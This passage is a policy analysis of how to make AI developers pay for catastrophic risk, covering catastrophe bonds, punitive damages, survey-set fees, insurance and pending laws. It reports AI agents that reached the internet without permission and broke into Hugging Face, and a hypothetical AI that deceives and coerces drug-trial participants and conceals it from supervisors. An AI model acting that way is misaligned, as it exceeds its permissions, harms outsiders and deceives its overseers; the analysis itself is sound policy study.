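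The Covid-19 outbreak began in China on December 31, 2019. Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds* reports that the last trigger condition was met on March 31. That condition was exponential growth of cases in poor countries, according to Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*. By then, the world had about 750,000 reported cases, 4,653 of them in the countries the facility covered. An independent firm confirmed the result in mid-April. On April 27 the facility allocated $195.84m to 64 countries, and had transferred all of it by September 30, according to the World Bank (2020).

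Most of the delay before the allocation came from the trigger, which depended on reported cases. ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* notes that many poor countries could not get enough tests to prove they had cases. An investor quoted there said the transaction had worked well for investors but had not provided fast funding.

The size of the payout also depended on terms set in advance. Artemis reports that the riskier layer, worth $150m, lost everything, while the safer layer, worth $275m, could lose at most 16.67% in a coronavirus outbreak. Investors therefore kept more than half of their money during a global pandemic. *The devil’s in the detail*, a later appraisal, notes that the catastrophe bonds had paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks of 2018 and 2019 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It quotes Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist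 of the World Bank, who called the facility "an embarrassing mistake".

### Testing the triggers on the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform in July 2026, and Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to some internal data and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. The company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose model they were using.

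According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led its staff to the agents' activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible. The announcement was quick, but it depended on OpenAI examining its own records and publishing what it found.

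Nobody has published a figure for Hugging Face's losses. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100m worth of computing power to help the platform's users build defences, but this request doesn't measure the damage. OpenAI's costs are a little clearer. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts valued the computing power for OpenAI's investigation at between $4m and $15m, though OpenAI may have diverted some of it from other research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that new security controls would increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%.

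California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the attack. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that no court had yet ruled on the claims.

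If OpenAI had sponsored a catastrophe bond before July, the outcome would have depended almost entirely on its trigger:

| Trigger | When the public evidence would have met it |
|---|---|
| An AI system breaks into another company | July 16 |
| The sponsor's AI system breaks into another company | July 21 |
| More than $1bn of damage | Not met on any published figure |
| A court finds the sponsor liable | Not met when California sued in November |
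| Industry-wide losses pass a set level | Unknown, because nobody published the victim's losses |

The two quickest triggers would have taken money investors had set aside for a catastrophe, although the known damage was limited. A trigger that paid in proportion to the loss would have avoided this, but someone would first have had to measure the loss. With the combined version, the money could have gone into escrow in July and would probably have stayed there until the lawsuit ended.

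The incident also shows how hard it would be for investors to judge the risk beforehand. According to OpenAI's August account, an internal team saw in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not yet understand how significant this was. If OpenAI had sold a catastrophe bond in June, some of its staff would have known about a warning sign that investors had not seen, and the executives who approved the sale might not have known either.

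## Proposals for harms too large to be paid for

All the arrangements described so far need someone to pay and someone to collect, and a large enough disaster could leave neither. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil puts the largest liability insurance policies at about $10bn. US regulators value a life at about $10m, so a policy of that size would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10tn. According to Trout, all American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1tn, which also has to support every other policy they have sold.

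### Why the deposit stops working

A bond deters a developer only if losing it adds to what a disaster would cost the developer anyway. Suppose a developer owns $5bn, puts $1bn of it into a bond and then causes $1tn of damage. It goes bankrupt and loses $5bn, as it would have without the bond. The bond secures $1bn for any victims left to claim it, but gives the developer no further reason to avoid the disaster.

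Let a_i be the chance that developer i causes an accident it can survive, and x_i the chance that it causes one that ruins it. In the basic bond model, a dollar of bond cost (a_i + x_i)q + kT. If the bond adds nothing to the developer's loss in a ruinous accident, a dollar costs only

a_i q + kT.

Suppose both developers have a 1% chance of a survivable accident, and the unsafe one also has a 9% chance of a ruinous one. Their total risks are still 1% and 10%. With a one-year bond and perfect tracing, each dollar of the bond costs either developer 6 cents, so the cost ratio is 1 instead of 2.5. If every accident were ruinous, each would pay only the 5-cent carrying cost.

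Like collateral for a loan, a bond still deters if the owners fund it with savings that the company's creditors could not otherwise reach. A bond also helps if the owners could otherwise take money out of the company before the harm came to light. But in both cases the bond fails to deter a disaster that would kill the owners or leave no court to enforce it. To deter such a disaster, a payment must fall due before it happens, so the payment must depend on something people can observe by then.

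### Damages for a warning accident

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller accident in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

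In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and conceals this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been confident beforehand that a system with this flaw would do nothing worse.

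Suppose systems of some kind cause 100 such accidents, on average, for every catastrophe that costs $1tn. If each accident carries $10bn in punitive damages, the developer's expected payments equal the expected cost of the catastrophe, even though it would never pay for the catastrophe itself:

| | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a warning accident | 1% | 10% |
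| Yearly chance of a $1tn catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost of the catastrophe | $100m | $1bn |
| Expected punitive damages | $100m | $1bn |

The unsafe developer expects to pay ten times as much as the safe one, because there is no carrying cost to narrow the gap. If the unsafe developer values permission to operate at $150m, as in the basic example, it will leave. The safe developer, which values permission at $100m, only breaks even.

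The scheme works here only if developers can pay $10bn. If there were ten warning accidents per catastrophe instead of 100, developers would have to pay $100bn for each one, which would bankrupt most of them, so the harm would again be too large to be paid for. A regulator could secure the $10bn in advance by requiring a bond that a warning accident triggers. But at 5% a year, the bond would cost each developer $500m annually, and the ratio of the developers' total costs would fall from 10 to 2.5.

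Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

- N is the expected harm too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable loss that the developer could expect to cause.
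- E_P measures how closely the accident is tied to catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected loss also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average for all the developer's compensable accidents.

In Weil's example, 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1tn catastrophe. N is therefore $2bn (0.2% of $1tn), and each participant receives $20m on top of compensation. The $2bn total covers the risk only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the developer's expected payment was only $200m for a $2bn risk. Applied strictly, the formula corrects this, because C_T would be $1m (10% of $10m) instead of $10m, and the damages would rise to $20bn. But a jury would then have to estimate how likely the accident had been. Weil suggests measuring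 C_T by the harm the system has actually done, which would bring back the undercharge.

A developer may also be able to prevent warning accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the unsafe developer adds a filter that stops half of its warning accidents and none of its catastrophes. It now causes 50 accidents per catastrophe, so the damages for each accident should be $20bn. If courts kept awarding $10bn, the filter would cut the developer's expected damages from $1bn to $500m. If the filter stopped every warning accident, the developer would pay nothing. Replying to readers of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted that this could happen, and said that damages should therefore depend heavily on E_P. Setting damages this way requires evidence about how precautions affect a disaster that has never occurred.

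Hiding an accident may be cheaper still. A developer facing $10bn in damages for a $10m accident would willingly pay the victims several times their losses to settle privately. If developers hid half of their warning accidents, courts would have to double the damages for the rest, which would give developers even more reason to hide accidents.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate these links consistently, and warns that companies might see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil answers such doubts by arguing that juries only need to be roughly right on average, and that they know more after a failure than a regulator does before one. But defensible estimates could differ enormously. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one expert might have put the chance that such agents would cause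 a $1tn catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 100,000. Damages would be $1bn using the first estimate and $10m using the second, even if everyone agreed on the rest of the formula.

American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them far exceed the victim's loss. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the loss. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. With a statute, developers would also know before the first accident that they risk these damages, which deter only developers that expect them.

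### A fee set by a survey

Trout would charge developers for risk in advance, through a fee paid to the government each time they train a model above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed regularly on how likely those disasters were. If a disaster would cost $1tn and the experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100m. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $1bn. Developers would pay whether or not anything went wrong, so the fee can discourage them from risking even a disaster that would leave nobody to sue.

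Experts might not think hard about their answers, and developers have a reason to lie. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. The information score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer / average share that respondents predicted),

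where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore earns more if it is more common than people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. Suppose experts must choose between a high risk of 1 in 1,000 and a low risk of 1 in 10,000. Before they look at the evidence, they think it equally likely that it will worry 60% of them or only 20%. An expert who turns out to be worried then puts a 75% chance on the 60% case and predicts that half the experts will answer "high". An expert who isn't worried predicts a third. If everyone answers honestly, the information scores are:

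| Answer | 60% of experts are worried | 20% of experts are worried |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.34 | -0.59 |
| Low risk | -0.34 | 0.24 |

A worried expert expects to score 0.11 by answering "high" and -0.19 by answering "low". An unworried expert expects to score 0.05 by answering "low" and -0.28 by answering "high". Both do best by answering truthfully, provided they expect most of the other experts to do so.

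A developer's answer also affects its fee. Suppose the fee depends on the average estimate of 100 respondents. If a worried developer answers "low", the average falls by nine in a million, which saves the developer $9m on each training run. An honest answer is worth about 0.3 points, so the government would have to pay about $30m per point to outweigh the saving on a single run. Trout suggests raising the payments dramatically. The government could do this for developers alone, but an independent expert paid at the same rate might end up owing nearly $18m.

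Larger payments strengthen the incentive to lie when the developer knows something that nobody else does. Suppose its staff have found a dangerous flaw that outsiders have not heard about, so it is sure that only 20% of respondents will answer "high". The honest answer now scores -0.59 and the lie 0.24. At $30m per point, the truth serum would pay the developer about $25m more for lying, on top of the $9m saved on the fee. The method can draw out opinions that respondents have reason to think others share, but it is much less suited to a developer's exclusive knowledge of its own model, which a safety bond is supposed to reveal.

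Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's own fee. The developer then can't lower its fee by lying, but the fee no longer reflects what only that developer knows. The developer also has a reason to exaggerate the risk, because its answer still affects its rivals' fees.

Developers might also agree to answer "low" together. To prevent this, Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers. He would also bar participants from surveying experts themselves just beforehand, since their predictions have to come from what they know about the risk. Trout cites one encouraging test of the truth serum but acknowledges that it needs more testing.

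Even if survey respondents answer honestly, the resulting fee might not reward care. Trout recommends that the fee depend on the computing power used in training, and the sample survey question is about models of a given size, not a particular developer. A fee based only on computing power would not reflect a developer's precautions, and neither would the shares in Friedman's liability proposal. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees the US government once charged nuclear operators based on their reactors' power output. To reward care, the fee would have to vary with each developer's precautions, and someone would have to inspect those precautions.

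Part of the revenue would help pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1m each, the project receives $16m in total, while a project with a single gift of $4m receives no public money. The formula favours research that helps several developers, which each of them would otherwise leave the others to fund.

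### Developers that misjudge their own risk

A survey of 100 people has a clear advantage over a bond because one overconfident developer hardly affects the result, whereas a bond relies entirely on what the developer believes. Suppose a cautious developer has a 2% risk but thinks it is 5%, while a careless one has a 10% risk but thinks it is 1%. If harm is prompt and traceable, the cautious developer would expect a one-year bond of $100m to cost it $10m, and the careless one would expect $6m. If a customer offers $8m for posting the bond, only the careless developer will accept.

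The same problem can arise when developers are right on average. Suppose five developers each have a 5% risk, and their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will typically be about 2.7%. With ten developers, it will typically be about 1.9%. The developer most willing to post a bond may therefore just be the one that most underestimates its risk.

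Trout compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one that most overestimated the prize's value. The company that builds powerful AI fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Companies can correct their estimates when accidents are frequent, but not when a catastrophe has yet to happen. Start-up founders also tend to be unusually optimistic, and venture capital encourages them to take large risks.

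Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. An overconfident developer would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer that the risk was acceptable. A voluntary market would miss many of these developers, because overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance. Insurers can suffer from the winner's curse too, since the insurer that most underestimates a risk will offer the lowest price. Trout argues that long-established insurers have learned to allow for this by charging more when a risk is uncertain.

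### Can insurers make developers safer?

Researchers disagree about how well insurers would do this job. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most when it covers rare, large accidents that harm outsiders, because companies already face some pressure from customers over unsafe products. Insurers make more effort with a few large clients than with many small ones. A single insurer has more reason to invest in safety research, since no rival can use the results to undercut it. Insurers owned by their policyholders also tend to be better at preventing losses. Strict liability helps too, because it gives lawyers less room to get a client out of paying.

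Trout contrasts two ways of making insurance compulsory:

| | Likely to achieve little | More promising |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few leading developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Specified catastrophes, including weapons and infrastructure failure |
| Amount of cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
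| Insuring through the developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

Without the ban on subsidiaries, the largest companies would insure themselves, and a subsidiary is unlikely to be stricter than its parent wants. Insurers might still be reluctant to cover catastrophes. Trout expects any that did offer cover to add exclusions or charge more than 10% of the limit a year, which is over $200m for $2bn of cover.

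In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can do much about many AI risks, because they have done so little about cyberattacks. Most companies kept attacks secret, so insurers had poor data. Insurers judged clients by questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a client that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. They did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response.

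Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to provide useful data. For most other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports first.

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of insurers. A cyber insurer that asks too many questions can lose clients to a less demanding rival. A sole insurer of a handful of AI developers would not have this problem, and could employ specialists, as the main liability insurer of American nuclear plants does. It would still have no past catastrophes to learn from. Trout acknowledges that insurers do badly with dangers they have not imagined, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long Covid-19 lockdowns, though governments did not foresee these either.

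Even Trout's preferred policy would pay for 0.2% of a $1tn catastrophe. Trout expects precautions against disasters insurers can cover to make worse ones less likely too. Weil assumes the same about warning accidents. Both proposals would therefore fail if the worst disasters had different causes from the smaller ones.

### Licensing before release

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, writing in Lawfare in 2024, would probably choose regulation by government agencies over liability if they could have only one. They see liability mainly as a way to fill the gap until such regulation exists. An October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams makes a more basic objection, that bonds, insurance and compensation funds all assume money can make up for the harm. It calls for federal licences, independent testing before release and legal power to halt a model, with insurance and compensation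 funds as further conditions of the licence.

In reply to the Lawfare article, Weil argues that nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe. A developer that must pay for the risks it creates has a reason to look for better methods, while one that only has to follow rules can stop looking once it complies. Regulators also have to estimate the risk before the system has failed, in order to decide how strict to be.

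Weil would combine licensing with insurance by having the regulator decide how much cover a model needs, instead of whether to allow it. For the largest risks, this becomes a yes-or-no decision again. The regulator can require only as much cover as insurers will sell, which leaves the worst outcomes uncovered, or require more, which in effect bans the model.

A refusal or a halt order doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay, which makes it better suited than a bond to a disaster that money cannot repair. But the regulator has to recognise the danger first, and tests can easily miss rare harms.

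### What the law requires now

No American law appears to require a frontier developer to post a bond or to show that it could pay for a catastrophe. California's SB 53 makes large developers report their risks and safeguards and, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, caps penalties at $1m, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of damage. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes another state bill that would make major developers devote a share of their research to safety and have that work independently verified.

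The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make large developers publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess them at least every six months. The bill's rules on registration, reporting and audits impose administrative fees and fines but do not require a bond or insurance.

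The fines for breaking the reporting rules go up to $1m per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would have to last more than 27 years before the fines reached $10bn, so they would do little to stop a developer from hiding a warning accident if Weil's damages were also in force.

The bill also forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. This protects the auditor's independence, but it would probably prevent a surety or an insurer from doing the audit, even though the money they could lose is their main reason to be thorough. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier shows that it spotted the problem and that the developer failed to make the changes it recommended. The licence therefore works rather like a bond posted by the verifier instead of the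 developer.

Other federal proposals also rely on direct rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to Benedetto and Lewis's *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (2026). The summary of Anthropic's draft bill in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists tests, public reports, outside evaluators and court orders to halt a model, but no bond or insurance. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions, which government auditors could check. Such a duty would not in itself ensure that a developer that breached it could pay for the harm.
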